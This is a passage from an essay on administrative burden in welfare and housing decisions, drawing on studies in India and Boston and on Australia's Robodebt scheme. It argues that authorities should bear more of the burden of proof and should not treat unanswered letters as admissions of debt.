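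The Indian applicants were mostly women from the Irula, an Indigenous group with high rates of poverty and landlessness. Applying meant losing a day's pay, travelling to a distant office and paying for photocopies. Officials sometimes demanded bribes or claimed an application had never arrived. Local coordinators from a charity therefore told families to keep dated copies, and asked officials to sign them at each follow-up visit. Some women were afraid to speak to officials alone. Residents of one village said their elected leader had pushed them down the list for housing because they hadn't supported him.

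A provisional decision does little good if the person never hears about it. A housing authority near Boston generally gave applicants ten days to respond. One woman had followed up on her application for about a decade before she learned that she was no longer on the list. The authority also wrote to applicants before refusing them over a criminal record, so that they could respond first. Few replied, and a senior official wondered whether the letters were arriving.

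Another woman, an immigrant from El Salvador, appealed successfully with a case manager's help. She still didn't know why the authority had refused her, and said she wouldn't appeal again because "I don't wanna bother anybody". She got the decision changed but gained little sense that she could influence decisions, the reverse of Jones's case, in which the agency thanked Jones but ignored her letter.

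Lawyers and case managers also knew what a reviewer needed to hear. A tenant on her own might apologise and promise that the problem wouldn't happen again, while a lawyer would explain that the tenant was in treatment and that her doctor would reassess her medication. Both accounts may describe the same situation, but the lawyer's gives the authority a reason to change its decision.

Karusala and colleagues reached many participants through charities and lawyers, so their study probably overstates how many people have such help. It also can't show how much difference the help makes. But if people with a committed case manager find the process this hard, those without one are unlikely to find it easier.

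Psyche argues that individual appeals favour better-off people and leave the errors with everyone else. Suppose an agency makes 100 wrong decisions in each of two groups. In the richer group 40% of people appeal, in the poorer group 10% do, and 90% of appeals succeed. The agency then has 64 errors left in the richer group and 91 in the poorer one. Appeals have helped both groups but created a gap between them. Abolishing appeals would close the gap by leaving 100 errors in each group, which is worse for both. It makes more sense to help the poorer group appeal.

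### Should the authority have to prove its decision right?

Karusala and colleagues ask whether policy and technology could help the state take on more of the burden of communication, proof and redress. A stronger proposal would require whoever runs the system to prove that any disputed decision is right. The authority chose to act, and it has the records, the lawyers and often the power to demand documents from others. Murphy described a "profound asymmetry" between the government and the people it pursued, and thought it fundamental that a debt have a proper legal basis before the state demands payment.

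The main objection is that some facts are known only to the person affected. No employer can confirm what a gardener earns in cash, and no database reliably shows whether someone's partner has moved in. An authority that had to prove such things without asking would either pay nearly everyone or start investigating people's private lives. Many claimants would rather answer a question than have an official look through their bank account or visit their neighbours.

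This is a good reason to let the authority ask questions, but not to let it decide against people whenever their answers are incomplete. People can have a duty to report what only they know, while the authority bears the loss if the evidence is still inconclusive after both sides have made a reasonable effort. The duty should also depend on what the authority is doing. It can fairly ask people applying for a new benefit to show that they qualify, because otherwise it has no evidence to base a decision on. But when it wants to recover old payments, the recipient has usually shown this already and may have thrown the papers away.

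To accuse someone of fraud, the authority should also have to prove that the person knew the information was false, and an unanswered questionnaire should never be enough proof.

### Making the burden lighter

The simplest remedy is to have someone help people answer. Glenn describes two men whose debts or suspected debts disappeared once they gave their earnings over the phone. Ms M, by contrast, described at least eight contacts with the department in three months. It had no record of some of them, and she was still waiting for a review. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more face-to-face support and social workers, and suggested considering a national phone line for advocates. It also wanted the government to consider the role of community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding.

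Such help works only for people who know they need it. Near Boston, legal services were so short of staff that most focused on people about to lose their homes, and fewer took on refused applications. An authority shouldn't rely on charities to make up for faults in its letters, but it could ask everyone it writes to whether they want an advocate to call, and let them name a case manager who gets a copy of every letter.

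Authorities can also use the information they already hold. Ms H would never have had a debt if somebody had read the 2010 note on her file. But Robodebt also reused data, and reuse does not protect people if the authority searches its records only for reasons to demand money. The authority should have to look equally hard for evidence in the person's favour, and check that the data are sufficient to decide the question. For example, a fortnightly benefit depends on fortnightly earnings, which an authority cannot work out from an annual total.

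The most important change is to stop treating silence as an admission. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people, half of whom owe money. If 40% of those who owe money and 30% of those who don't ignore the letter, 350 people will stay silent. Of these, 200 (57%) owe money, so silence raises the probability of a debt by only seven percentage points. An agency that treated all 350 as debtors would be wrong about 150 of them.

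Some people who owe money would learn to ignore letters, but the agency can still telephone them, ask the employer, and raise a debt if the employer's answer supports it. This costs more per case, so the agency would have to go back to pursuing the strongest cases.

The royal commission also recommended that officials not start or continue collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly authorises them to. That would have spared Ms H the debt collector's letter. The commission also recommended restoring a six-year limit on court action to recover debts, but this would have helped her less. The tax office told people with simple affairs to keep their records for only two years, and many Robodebt letters concerned earnings less than six years old. A better rule would let the authority demand documents only for as long as people had to keep them. For anything older,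 the authority would have to get the evidence itself or drop the claim.
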